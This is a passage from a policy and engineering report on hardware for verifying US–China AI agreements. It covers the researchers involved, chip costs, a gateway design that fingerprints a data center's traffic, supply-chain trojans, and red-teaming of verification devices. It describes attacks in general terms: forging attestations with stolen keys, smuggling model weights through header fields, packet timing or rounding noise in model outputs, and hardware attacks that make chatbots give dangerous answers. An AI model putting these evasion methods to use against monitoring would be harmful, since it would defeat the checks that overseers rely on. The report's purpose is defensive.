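| Mauricio Baker | Led the six-layer overview; contributed to the study of network taps | Commented on Cankaya's system design and the IFP report |
| Gabriel Kulp | Co-wrote the six-layer overview; works on power measurements | Attended the Berkeley workshop and spoke at AViD |
| Aaron Scher | Led MIRI's proposed agreement; co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues | Commented on Cankaya's system design |
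| Onni Aarne | Worked on FlexHEG; co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues | |
| Ben Harack and Ben Bucknall | Each led one report and co-wrote the other's | |
| Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann | Co-wrote the papers by Bucknall and colleagues and Shih and colleagues | |
| James Petrie | Worked on FlexHEG | Represented FLI, a FlexHEG donor, at the Berkeley workshop |
| Aidan O'Gara | Co-wrote a paper on hardware-enabled mechanisms | Program officer at Longview Philanthropy |

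Cankaya also wrote or co-wrote at least three of the seven technical designs. The wider group is less concentrated. Harack and colleagues list more than 20 affiliations, and the university researchers at AViD came from several branches of computer science. The claim that the network is small is therefore more accurate for the people designing hardware for treaties than for everyone who has written about verification.

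Close contact lets the group work quickly. The tap study and the gateway design both appeared in their current form in April 2026, and the MIRI draft that combined taps, reruns and sealed computers followed in June. Contributors could reuse the same assumptions about attackers without settling them again for each paper. The Berkeley group could also agree on the outline of a system in two days, which would have been much harder for 40 strangers.

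Few people who are qualified to check a design have no stake in it. Baker and Scher were sensible choices to comment on Cankaya's first version, but both had helped develop the ideas behind it. Cankaya published the draft early and stated its claims strongly, hoping that people from other fields would correct them.

Outside readers can notice things that regular contributors miss. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes proposals for verifying AI agreements, treated zero-knowledge proofs as requiring too much computation. In mid-2026 a reader who claimed no expertise tested very small models and found that a proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation. But the reader pointed out that the prover would need to prove only a random sample. With 0.1 percent of a data center's computing power, it could prove about one in every billion tokens, the fragments of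 text that a model produces.

Plan A acknowledged in August that it had overlooked this possibility. One newcomer had thus reopened a question that specialists had largely set aside. It remains unsettled, because experts then warned that each proof might have to cover all the text before the token, which could multiply the computation needed by another 10,000.

Some authors have also worked for funders, which could bias grant decisions. O'Gara's technical knowledge should help Longview judge proposals, and in such a small field a funder may struggle to find reviewers with no connection to the applicants. But someone who has argued in print for a technology may be slow to see that another approach is better. FLI has a similar problem, since it has funded FlexHEG research and has employed one of the concept's developers. Neither case is evidence of an improper decision, but without a public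 list of Longview's awards, outsiders cannot check whether they favored approaches its staff had supported.

Policy advice can also come from people who might benefit from it. The IFP report recommends testbeds, grants and prize competitions for verification. Milton, whose company could apply for this funding, commented on the report. IFP also notes that Lucid is among those developing the report's proposed contest, in which teams try to cheat and to catch each other cheating. The recommendations may still be right, but support from Amodo and Lucid should not count as independent confirmation.

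### Chinese participation

The field's largest gap is in China, which would probably be the other party to an agreement. The Berkeley group thought an AI safety community was emerging on the mainland but found almost nobody there working on treaty verification. The group was looking from outside and could have missed engineers at military or state institutes that do not publicize their work. In July, Carnegie Endowment (2026) described technical research in the wider field of frontier AI safety as newer in China than in the United States.

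The absence matters even for designs that need no mutually trusted chip. The reruns in Cankaya's system require a set of computers that China trusts, which American engineers cannot supply. Chinese specialists would also have to inspect the optical parts that both sides share and look for ways the other side's equipment could be used to steal secrets.

IFP acknowledged that American government involvement could make other countries trust the technology less. It wrote that several governments would ideally take part in the research or at least be able to observe it, but it judged a quick start more important. Chinese engineers who see the system only after it is finished may demand changes to its basic design, which would use up some of the time saved by the quick start.

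Shih and colleagues' paper, published on November 24, 2026, fills part of the gap. They examine how to turn broad goals into claims that each country could check, using oversight, proofs or infrastructure, and how research on verification could earn both sides' trust. The 12 authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, Chinese scholars best known for their work on international affairs.

The Berkeley group's description is already out of date for policy research, since Chinese scholars have published a detailed study of the subject. Much less has changed in engineering, where none of the five prototypes in the sample comes from a Chinese team. Shih and colleagues say that identifying arrangements both countries would accept will require more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry.

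## Does verification need its own chips, and what would they cost?

The first devices for checking compliance with an AI agreement probably do not need custom chips, because engineers can build a network tap or a gateway from FPGAs and optical parts already on sale. A custom chip is necessary if the checking circuits have to be inside the AI chip, where they are hardest to remove or spoof. A small stand-alone chip on an older manufacturing process would cost roughly $7 million, most of it for engineers' time. A rival government might still not trust it, because nobody can yet prove that a factory made exactly the circuits in a published design.

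### From design to working chip

To make a small guarantee processor, the part of FlexHEG that checks an AI chip's work against the agreed rules, engineers would describe its circuits in code, either from scratch or by extending an open design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests building on something like OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that Google helped start. The engineers would then simulate the design and look for mistakes, which at this stage take only their time to fix. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) calls this checking "perhaps the most significant" challenge in chip design.

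Software turns the finished code into a layout, which gives the exact shapes in every layer of the chip. At tapeout, the team sends the layout to the factory. For each layer, the factory makes a mask, a plate that works like a stencil. It uses all the masks for the design, called a mask set, to build the circuits on a silicon wafer. The chips are then cut apart, put into packages with electrical contacts, and tested, often by other companies.

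The 2026 schedule from Europractice (2025), which gives universities and small companies access to chip factories, shows how long this takes. For one 65-nanometer (nm) run at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, teams had to reserve a place by December 23, 2025, and deliver the final layout by April 19, 2026. TSMC expected to ship the chips on July 3, about ten weeks after tapeout. The nanometer number identifies a generation of manufacturing. Newer generations have smaller numbers and produce denser chips, but they take longer. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) allowed four months for a 7 nm run.

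If the chips have an error, the team has to change the layout and wait for another run. A security chip would probably need eFuses, tiny fuses that the chip burns once to store a key or a version number. At 65 nm, TSMC supports them in only one of the two factories on the schedule. That factory's next run was in October, and reservations closed on June 30, three days before the first chips were due. A team had to either book the October run before seeing the first chips or wait for a run in 2027. The October chips were due on January 3, 2027, so an error would have delayed even a team that booked early by six months.

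Chips made from a correct design can still be defective. The NSF workshop reported that factory tests miss at least ten times as many defective data center chips as the industry's targets allow. Some of these chips occasionally give a wrong answer without warning. In a network tap, such a chip could produce a wrong hash and make an honest prover appear to be cheating.

### Shared wafers and full mask sets

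Small teams avoid paying for a whole mask set by joining a shared run, in which several customers' designs share a wafer. Europractice publishes prices for these runs. For a team that wants its own masks, the most recent figures are in *TSMC 130 nm status*, July 2026 slides by OMEGA, a French research center that designs chips for physics experiments. The slides give the price of an engineering run, which covers a full mask set and the first wafers. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* gives older, rougher estimates for masks on the newest processes.

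| Purchase | Process | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run, 5 × 5 mm | UMC 180 nm | €16,750 | Europractice |
| Shared run, 5 × 5 mm | UMC 110 nm | €24,300 | Europractice |
| Shared run, 4 × 4 mm | UMC 65 nm | €43,750 | Europractice |
| Shared run, 4 × 4 mm | UMC 40 nm | €70,500 | Europractice |
| Shared run, 4 × 4 mm | GlobalFoundries 12 nm | €440,000 | Europractice, at €27,500 per mm² |
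| Own masks and first wafers | UMC 110 nm | $300,000 | OMEGA |
| Own masks and first wafers | TSMC 65 nm | $750,000 | OMEGA |
| Masks alone | 7 nm | Over $10 million | SemiAnalysis |
| Masks alone | 3 nm | Up to about $40 million | SemiAnalysis |

A shared run typically delivers a few dozen chips, enough for testing with some left over for laboratories to take apart, but too few to equip a large cluster. With its own masks, the team could order as many wafers as it needed. A standard 300-millimeter wafer holds about 4,000 chips of 4 × 4 mm before losses, so roughly 25 wafers would supply one for each of the AI chips in a cluster of 100,000.

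Leading-edge wafers are also expensive. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* gives a rumored price of $30,000 per wafer for TSMC's 2 nm process. A verification team would have little reason to buy its own masks for such a process. If it needed circuits this advanced, it would do better to persuade a chipmaker to include them in an AI chip, since the chipmaker must pay for that chip's masks anyway.

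Some of the cheapest options for making chips are disappearing. According to OMEGA's slides, TSMC decided to stop accepting new designs and changes to existing masks on its 90 nm and 130 nm processes from October 1, 2026, so a team that found an error after September could not fix it on those processes. OMEGA expected moving its own chip to another process to delay it by 12 to 18 months. Mynavi News (2026) reported that TSMC's older production lines were underused and that demand was growing for advanced packaging, which AI chips need.

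The German research institute IHP still offers a cheap 130 nm option for teams that publish their designs, which a verification team would probably want to do anyway. IHP charges €1,000 to €1,500 per square millimeter, depending on how much space customers book in total. At the higher rate, a 5 × 5 mm chip would cost €37,500. IHP delivers 20 unpackaged chips in about six months.

### A budget for one small chip

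The budget below covers a modest guarantee processor that stores keys, checks signatures, reads sensors and signs a log. The FlexHEG report estimates that designing a trustworthy guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. The budget is based on 20 person-years at $250,000 each, including overheads, and an exchange rate of $1.15 per euro. The salary, software and testing costs are assumptions, while the manufacturing cost is Europractice's price for one 65 nm block.

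| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design and checking | 20 person-years | $5.00 million |
| Design software and licensed circuits | Assumption | $0.50 million |
| First shared run | One 4 × 4 mm block | $0.05 million |
| Packaging, circuit boards and tests | Assumption | $0.15 million |
| Finding and fixing errors | 3 person-years | $0.75 million |
| Second shared run | One 4 × 4 mm block | $0.05 million |
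| Second round of packaging and tests | Assumption | $0.15 million |
| **Total** | | **$6.65 million** |

Staff costs make up 86 percent of the total, and the two shared runs less than 2 percent. The total would fall to $4.2 million if the design took 10 person-years and rise to $11.7 million if it took 40. A second attempt costs little to manufacture, but it requires paying a skilled team for months. With ten engineers, the project would last about three years.

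The budget covers only a few dozen working samples. An engineering run at TSMC's 65 nm price would add $750,000, and a serious error found after that could require new masks.

The staffing estimate dates from April 2025, and AI tools that write circuit designs may reduce the staffing needed. The NSF workshop warned that faster design leaves relatively more checking to do, so the savings could be smaller than the tools' speed suggests. As a rough check on the schedule, OpenTitan took more than four years to go from Google's announcement of the project in November 2019 to its partners' announcement of the first commercial chips in February 2024. OpenTitan's total cost does not seem to be public, and the FlexHEG report gives no price for it or for Caliptra, a similar open design for data center chips.

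A processor this small would fall well short of the FlexHEG report's ideal, which is a guarantee processor that can repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip. That means more than 10 trillion simple operations a second, far too many for a chip this size on a 65 nm process. At 12 nm, the two shared runs would cost about $1 million instead of $100,000, and the design would need more work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that protecting a chip against attackers who read its secrets from its power use or timing takes space, electricity and design effort that current proposals mostly leave out.

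### What a custom chip could add

An FPGA lets both governments read the configuration that defines its circuits, but that configuration runs on a chip that another company designed. Some of the chip's circuits are fixed, including those that connect it to the outside. A tap also needs a transceiver to turn pulses of light into bits, and Cankaya notes that this requires a sophisticated processor of its own. Neither government can fully inspect such parts. A custom chip's entire design could be public, and inspectors could check random samples of the chip against it.

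FPGAs have security advantages too. Their regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot. The manufacturer does not know what circuits the buyer will load, whereas it can see from a custom chip's layout exactly where everything is. The buyer can also load different versions of the same circuit, so that a backdoor built for one arrangement fails on another.

Location gives a stronger reason for custom silicon. The FlexHEG report describes four ways to add its checks to AI hardware.

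| Option | How it works | Help needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A program on the host computer keeps signed records of the work | Little, where the hardware already has protected areas | The operator can run other software instead |
| Firmware | New code runs on processors already in the AI hardware | The component's maker must sign the code | Physical attacks can bypass the signature check |
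| Retrofit | Engineers add a card or replace an existing part, such as the network card | The data center operator, and possibly the chipmaker | An attacker may separate it from the AI chip or feed it false data |
| Integration | The AI chip or its circuit board includes the guarantee processor | The chipmaker must take part in the design | It cannot protect existing chips |

Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip gives it the best access to data. Signals that never leave the chip are difficult to falsify, and a thief cannot divert chips before the processor is added. Petrie, who co-wrote the FlexHEG report, takes integration much further in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). The paper proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip, which only a chipmaker could do. Each block would check for a valid license, so an attacker could not free the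 chip by disabling one of them.

The report estimates that chipmakers would need one to four years to add a guarantee processor to all leading designs. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If chipmakers began in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034.

A retrofit could arrive sooner, and the report identifies the network card as the most promising place for one. The card handles traffic between servers, and some data center operators already replace Nvidia's version with their own. It also carries much less data than the links inside the server. The report estimates that encrypting all data passing between an Nvidia H100 and its memory would take the equivalent of about 11 percent of the chip's computing power, compared with about 0.5 percent for the slower link to the wider network.

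Even a device that shuts down an AI chip after tampering could sit outside the chip. Capacitors beside the chip, for example, could destroy it with a voltage surge. If an agreement relies on detecting cheating after the fact, a tamper-evident enclosure that inspectors can examine may be enough.

The report estimates that a working system would cost outside developers $10 million to $100 million to build. This covers the enclosure, the processor and the software that checks the rules. The developers would still need cooperation from data center operators or chipmakers to install it.

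### A gateway that needs no shared chip

In Cankaya's system, each side uses its own processors. Simple parts, which both sides can inspect, control what information those processors receive and send. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four co-authors, applies this idea to a data center's connection with the outside world. They call their design the Secure Gateway Device.

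The main shared part is a passive fiber splitter. In its simplest form, it is glass fibers fused together so that light entering one fiber leaves through two. It contains no software or transistors. Either side can examine a splitter, or replace it and send the old one to a laboratory.

The gateway sits just inside the data center, usually after the point where incoming internet traffic has been decrypted. It works as follows:

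1. **Both sides agree on random numbers in advance.** Each side's device picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. The devices then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can control the result.
2. **The gateway cleans the packet headers.** Every packet of data carries technical fields, and some of their values are a free choice. When a data center opens a connection, for example, it can choose from about 28,000 port numbers, which is enough to hide almost 15 bits of a message. The gateway replaces these choices with the agreed random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place.
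3. **It evens out the timing.** A cheat could send a code through the gaps between packets. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. **The verifier's processor fingerprints the contents.** It computes hashes of the data in groups of packets.
5. **The prover checks the outgoing hashes.** A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier's processor sends out, and the prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving. The prover's equipment also resends them at controlled times, in case the verifier's processor is hiding a message in its timing.
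6. **The verifier checks the prover's equipment.** Another splitter returns a copy of the resent hashes to the verifier's processor, which would notice any change.

The verifier can then demand reruns, as with any other tap.

The hashing needs fairly little hardware. The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips serving users at full speed would send out about 40 gigabytes a second. Twelve hashing circuits could keep up with this, using about 13 percent of an FPGA that costs around $4,000. Storing a year of the cluster's traffic would cost the prover up to €22.5 million in hard drives, which the paper puts at less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. Grouping and compressing the data would greatly reduce the storage cost.

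Cankaya and co-authors expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months, with parts costing less than the team's time. Five engineers for four months would cost about $420,000 at the rate used above, or one sixteenth of the custom chip budget. The comparison is imperfect, because the demonstration would be a first trial of the idea and the chip budget includes a second attempt. But the gateway would show much sooner whether the basic approach works.

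### What the demonstration could prove

A test with one AI server, one gateway and one checking server could show that each side can detect unauthorized messages from the other's equipment. It could also show whether the gateway can keep up with a real connection. A software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a common data center link is more than 2,500 times faster. Engineers could also measure how much information still gets through in message timing and headers, and how often mismatches occur when neither side is cheating. FPGAs are good enough for all these tests because the results depend on the gateway's design, not on who made its chips.

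Some of the remaining weaknesses are outside the gateway's chips. The prover could send data out by radio or through the power lines, so guards and sensors have to protect the rest of the building. The prover could also hide data in the model's answers. If the verifier tolerates small rounding differences between the original run and a rerun, each token can carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data. A fully used cluster of 200,000 AI chips could leak around 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Reruns that reproduce the original exactly would largely prevent this.

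The gateway also monitors only the data that enters and leaves. A secret job inside the data center might produce a result short enough to send out through a tiny leak. Additional taps between the servers could help find such a job without any custom chip. But if a treaty required direct evidence of which instructions an AI chip had carried out, or a check that kept working after the chip left a guarded building, the demonstration would provide very little evidence that the requirement could be met. Meeting either requirement would probably take hardware integrated with the AI chip, or at least a strong enclosure around it.

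The demonstration also could not show that the gateway's own processors are free of backdoors. The design removes the need for a shared chip, but each side still needs chips it trusts. Cankaya's rule is that neither side should trust a processor that was not made and assembled in its own country. AMD, an American company, has TSMC manufacture the $4,000 FPGA in the paper's estimate. Read literally, the rule would let the United States use this FPGA to demonstrate the gateway but not to enforce a treaty.

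This leaves a smaller role for custom chips. Each country could make its own hashing chip in a domestic factory, and the other country would not have to trust it. The circuit is simple enough that an older manufacturing process might be sufficient, although the fastest links could require a newer one. Such a chip would make sense only after a demonstration had shown what the circuit must do.

### Why the factory matters

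A chip design may pass from its owner to an outside design house, which prepares the layout, and then to the factory that makes the masks, according to HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* estimates that packaging and testing may give up to ten more parties access to the chip. Any of these parties could be working for a government, and *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) warns that attackers can insert malicious circuits at several stages.

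An attack on the supply chain could be worse for a treaty than an attack on a finished device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats it as the more serious threat from states because one change at the factory can spread through an entire production run. The verifier cannot fix altered silicon with a software update and would have to replace every affected device.

Inspection works well against some of these attacks. If someone swaps 1 percent of the chips for altered ones during packaging, inspectors who open 300 at random have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one altered chip. If the factory changed the masks, every chip would carry the alteration and a single sample could reveal it. Both cases assume that the laboratory can recognize the change. An attack that alters only the doping of the silicon could escape notice no matter how many chips the inspectors open.

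Opening a chip usually destroys it, which makes it hard for one side to convince the other of what it found. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a Flashbots discussion, considered stopping halfway and keeping the rest of the chip as evidence. That raised the problem of proving which chip the remains came from, and the discussion did not produce a complete procedure. The two governments could each take their own samples, but a laboratory that reported a backdoor might still be lying to get its government out of the agreement.

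Another answer is to buy processors from three manufacturers, give them the same work and accept the result that at least two of them produce. An attacker would then need to corrupt two supply chains in compatible ways. The FlexHEG report warns that adding processors also gives an attacker more chances to plant one that disrupts the AI chip's work.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews the available defenses and finds that none is sufficient alone. It recommends several layers of protection, with the strictest reserved for the chips that would do the most harm if compromised. It also proposes neutral organizations that could check factories without exposing trade secrets. Verification chips would be a good first case, because relatively few would be needed and they could be made with older processes that have fewer secrets to protect.

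### Has anyone made one?

As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether anyone has funded or manufactured a custom chip for verifying an AI agreement. The unrestricted FlexHEG grants of 2024 or Longview's undisclosed awards could have paid for one, and a company or government could be working on one in private.

The published projects have not reached that stage. The FlexHEG report mentions one prototype, which monitors an AI chip's power use from outside. Open security chips such as OpenTitan exist, but they are designed to protect ordinary computers, and none checks an AI workload against a treaty.

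Nobody had built the Secure Gateway Device either when the paper appeared in 2026. Cankaya and co-authors asked other engineers to attempt a hardware demonstration and recommended that specialists then try to break it.

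## Have prototypes been attacked by anyone as capable as a state?

As of early December 2026, no state-level team is publicly known to have attacked a prototype built to verify an AI agreement. University researchers have used cheap equipment to successfully attack the commercial security features that some prototypes rely on. The prototypes may also have been tested in secret. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy offered to pay for attacks, but it has not named the recipients, and an intelligence agency would have little reason to announce an attack.

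### Three kinds of attacker

How strong a device has to be depends on who will try to defeat it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Onni Aarne and colleagues wrote for the think tank CNAS, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Longview describes the matching adversaries as follows:

- A **minimal adversary**, such as a typical company, is not looking for ways to break the rules.
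- A **covert adversary** will break the rules if it can, but badly wants to avoid detection.
- An **overt adversary** breaks the rules with little concern about detection.

Longview doubts that hardware can stop an overt adversary, and gives a rival state as its example. Devices may still be useful between the United States and China, because a state that stays in an agreement usually has a reason to cheat covertly. It benefits from a secret training run only while the other side keeps holding back, and discovery would end that restraint. A state that stops caring about discovery can expel the inspectors and disconnect the devices. No device can prevent this, although the other government would know that the agreement was over. That warning would come too late if the state had already trained most of a dangerous model in secret, so the devices have to work before the state cheats openly.

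These classes describe how much an attacker fears detection, not how skilled it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* instead sorts attackers by resources, into commercial actors, well-funded non-state groups and states. Under the two schemes combined, a treaty device must face a covert adversary with the resources of a state.

The verifier may also attack the device to steal the prover's models. Fear of detection protects less well against theft than against cheating, because discovering a theft does not undo it. Testers therefore have to try attacks from both the prover's and the verifier's side, and a device should meet a higher standard for leaks than for cheating.

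### Why a device does not have to be unbreakable

Longview argues that a device only has to make tampering less attractive than the alternatives. It can resist an attack, erase its keys when it senses one, or keep marks that an inspector will find later. Cameras, inspections and a ban on moving chips make tampering riskier still. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this standard to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which aims for evidence of tampering rather than equipment that nobody can open. CNAS considered tamper evidence a relatively feasible next step for AI chips and thought it could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware.

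Small chances of detection add up when violations are repeated. If each violation has the same independent chance of detection, the formula for random checks also applies to repeated violations.

| Chance of detection per violation | After 10 violations | After 50 violations | After 100 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

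A state with a 5 percent risk of being caught each time it cheated would probably get away with any single violation, but would have only an 8 percent chance of getting away with 50. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so a state might have to tamper with many devices to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls editing or probing thousands of chips one by one economically implausible, even for a state.

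The assumption of independence is the weak point, because a state might find a flaw that works every time and leaves no evidence. Suppose the other government puts the chance of this at 20 percent, and otherwise expects to detect 10 percent of violations. Its overall chance of catching a cheat could then never exceed 80 percent, however many violations took place. Its real position would be worse, because a state that has rehearsed on its own copies of the device knows whether it has such a flaw. That state could cheat only if it had one, and the inspectors would never catch it.

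Red-teaming could solve this problem, unlike more inspections of the same kind. It could find the flaw before an attacker does or give the government grounds to lower its 20 percent estimate. How far the estimate should fall depends on how closely the testers resemble the real attacker.

### What a state can do that a bug bounty cannot

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report. It suits software that anyone can download, and it would probably find many ordinary mistakes in a verification device. A state has at least four advantages over the people who usually take part in bug bounties.

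States have specialized chip laboratories. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they can strip the packaging from a chip, probe its wiring, edit its circuits with an ion beam, or reconstruct the whole design. Some universities and companies own similar equipment, but a bounty hunter working at home does not.

A government could also keep a team working on one device for years and destroy as many copies as it needed. A bounty hunter earns nothing until an attack succeeds, and a university team usually needs a result it can publish before its grant ends.

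A third advantage is access to the supply chain. A state can intercept a shipment, recruit an employee, or order a domestic manufacturer to change a part. No lawful contest would let participants do these things to a real supplier. IFP suggests that expert judges examine such routes on paper, because attacking a finished device would probably not show that someone could blackmail an employee or plant a backdoor at the factory.

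Finally, a state can keep a successful attack secret. Developers can repair a device after a researcher publishes an attack on it, but they may not learn of an attack found by an intelligence agency until the agreement has failed.

A private team could reproduce part of this by attacking a network tap, for about $1 million. This is only an estimate, because evaluation laboratories usually quote prices privately. Five specialists working for six months would cost $625,000, at the $250,000 a year used earlier for chip designers. Fifty copies of the $4,000 FPGA in the gateway design would add $200,000, and laboratory time is assumed to cost another $200,000. The total is more than a fifth of all the grants that donors have publicly labeled for hardware verification. Attacking the AI servers themselves would cost more, because IFP puts the price of one advanced server at hundreds of thousands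 of dollars.

Official certification gives weaker evidence than a sustained attack, because certification laboratories check a product against fixed requirements, while an attacker looks for whatever those requirements left out. Longview calls FIPS 140-3, the American and Canadian standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys, a good starting point but expects that securing AI chips will take new research. In recent years, manufacturers have also often waited more than a year for the government's part of the FIPS process.

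### What researchers have attacked so far

Most published attacks concern the protected areas used in confidential computing. Their weakness against physical attack was known. In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, Bellemare (2024) described the protected areas then available as insecure against such attacks and noted that users had to trust the chip's manufacturer.

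In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the keys recent Intel and AMD server processors use to sign attestations. It requires physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge a valid attestation for software that is not running. The researchers also showed that forged attestations could undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, which depends partly on the server's main processor. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop this kind of physical attack.

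The companies' position is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly fears hackers and dishonest software, but it is a serious problem for a treaty, because the prover owns the building and can open any server. In an inference-only agreement, a prover that had extracted these keys could sign statements that every chip was serving users while some of them trained a new model. The statements would be weak evidence of compliance unless guards or an enclosure kept the prover away from the hardware.

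Developers should test devices with cheap attacks first and hire more expensive specialists only for those that survive. If a university team can defeat a device for less than the price of a laptop, there is no point in paying for a state-level attack on it.

Reports from the last months of 2026 point to weaknesses in other parts of AI hardware. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reported that attackers could make models give faulty and dangerous answers by attacking the hardware that runs them. Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, pointed to attacks on the memory of AI chips, ways to bypass server firmware protection, and counterfeit chips. The firmware problem matters for verification because Lucid Computing's control board identifies a server partly by checking its firmware.

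AMD is responding to physical attacks by building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon, as Amir (2026) reported in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. The protection appears to be for AMD's reprogrammable chips, the type that designers want to use in network taps. It could make a future tap harder to open, but outside attackers would have to test it before two governments could rely on it.

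Much less is known about the devices designed for agreements. Longview said in 2025 that an existing prototype for checking a chip's location still needed to be assessed for resistance to key theft and deliberate signal delays. The table gives the public record as of early December 2026.

| Device | Published attack | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial confidential computing | Theft of signing keys, 2025 | Independent researchers |
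| Rahman and Tajdari's software for detecting training | 20 families of evasion strategies, 2026 | The developers themselves |
| Lucid's testbed devices | Planned | An independent team |
| Location prototype mentioned by Longview | None on record | |
| Amodo's taps and reruns | None on record | |
| Amodo's memory wipes | None on record | |
| Rinberg's reruns | None on record | |
| Manifund sensors | None on record | |

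Rahman and Tajdari's test is the most systematic in the table, but the same people designed the software and the attempts to fool it. Developers are useful attackers because they know where their own system is weak, but they are also likely to miss the weaknesses they overlooked when designing it.

The lack of attacks is partly due to how new the devices are. A full state-level attack on equipment that changes every month would waste money. Small attacks are still worthwhile at this stage because engineers can change a bench prototype much more easily than a finished chip.

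### Three ways to pay for attacks

Longview's call for proposals described three ways to fund this work. Longview wanted tests of both new devices and the security features of existing AI chips, and was especially interested in flaws that manufacturers cannot patch after making a chip.

| Model | Who takes part | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated team | Specialists on salary | Long access and close work with the developers | A few people may share the same blind spots |
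| Closed competition | Teams that organizers have vetted | Several approaches, with enough time and equipment | Organizers must supply hardware to every team |
| Open competition | Anyone | Unexpected ideas from outside the field | Few people can afford to attack expensive hardware |

Longview was open to all three. It thought the best applicant might be an experienced team that carried out its own attacks and ran several competitions. It also asked for results that would convince people without technical training, such as the diplomats and ministers who would have to decide whether to trust a device.

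Prize competitions make it hard to show that a device is secure against a capable attacker, because a team that spends a year failing to break it earns nothing and may never publish what it tried. If nobody claims the prize, the device may be strong, or the reward may have been too small to attract good attackers. A salaried team can record its methods, hours and failed attempts, which gives observers better reason to trust the result if it fails to break the device.

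CNAS proposed in January 2024 that the US government's cybersecurity agency set up red-teaming and bug bounty programs for AI chips. It suggested starting with a public prize for flaws in the security features of chips already on sale. TEE.fail suggests that capable researchers will do some of this work without a prize, at least for widely used commercial products. Breaking a prototype with no customers would bring them less fame, so its developers will probably have to pay them to try.

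IFP recommends simple prizes for problems with clear goals. One would reward a method that identifies a data center's workload from power and temperature readings, even when the operator tries to disguise the workload. IFP cites the ZPrize competitions, which distributed more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs. They roughly doubled performance in some categories and improved it up to 150 times in another. However, resistance to an unknown attack is harder to measure than speed.

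### A contest in cheating

IFP's more ambitious proposal is an adversarial grand challenge, which a new public-private consortium would coordinate. It works as follows:

1. AI companies and governments describe the kinds of agreement they might want in the future.
2. Teams from national AI institutes, companies or other organizations propose verification systems. Judges look for weaknesses on paper and choose the best proposals.
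3. Each chosen team receives a budget and a small cluster, on which it runs real AI work.
4. The teams sign a series of mock agreements and can install verification devices on their own clusters, or on each other's if both sides agree.
5. Teams win prizes for breaking an agreement without detection, or for proving that another team broke one.

The mock agreements could range from easy to extremely hard to verify. One might allow only inference, and another might ban the use of a particular model. IFP also suggests a rule that would allow reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, only if it were meant to make a model more aligned, but warns that this may be impossible to verify even in principle. It would be much better to discover that in a contest than after signing a treaty.

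The contest would also produce an estimate of how often violations go undetected, which ordinary red-teaming rarely does. If teams committed 20 violations and other teams caught them all, the result would still be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a device that misses up to 14 percent of such violations. If they caught all of 100 violations, that limit would fall to about 3 percent. These limits would apply only to the kinds of cheating that the contestants tried. Organizers would also need to penalize false accusations, or a team could win by accusing everyone.

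IFP says that a mock competition could not match the attacks that leading states might make against a real agreement. Contestants would have less money, less time and less at stake, and they could not corrupt a chip factory. The competition would give developers quick feedback that they now lack, but IFP does not regard it as a substitute for testing by intelligence services.

A national team might also hold back its best method, because its government might rather save it for a real treaty than win the prize. The contest results would then make the devices look safer than they are.

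### When testers want to keep the flaws

Intelligence agencies are the organizations best able to test a treaty device, but they have a reason not to report everything they find. IFP wants the US intelligence community to attack a pilot verifiable data center. An American agency that found a flaw could report it to the developers, which would help the United States catch a cheating rival. Or it could keep the flaw secret, either to spy through the devices or to let its own government cheat later.

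Governments already make choices like this about ordinary software. In 2017 the White House published rules for when American agencies should report a software flaw to the manufacturer and when they may keep it for intelligence work. The CIA and West German intelligence also secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG for years and read messages that other governments had encrypted with its machines. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to be wary if an American agency declared a verification device safe.

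Several replies reduce the problem, though none removes it.

Each state is both prover and verifier, so a state that keeps a flaw secret is also exposed to it. If the United States can use the flaw to cheat, China may find it and do the same. An agency that keeps quiet is betting that its rival will not find the flaw too, and that bet looks worse when both countries have strong laboratories and AI tools for finding flaws. But an agency whose government plans to cheat may still take the risk, especially if it believes it is well ahead.

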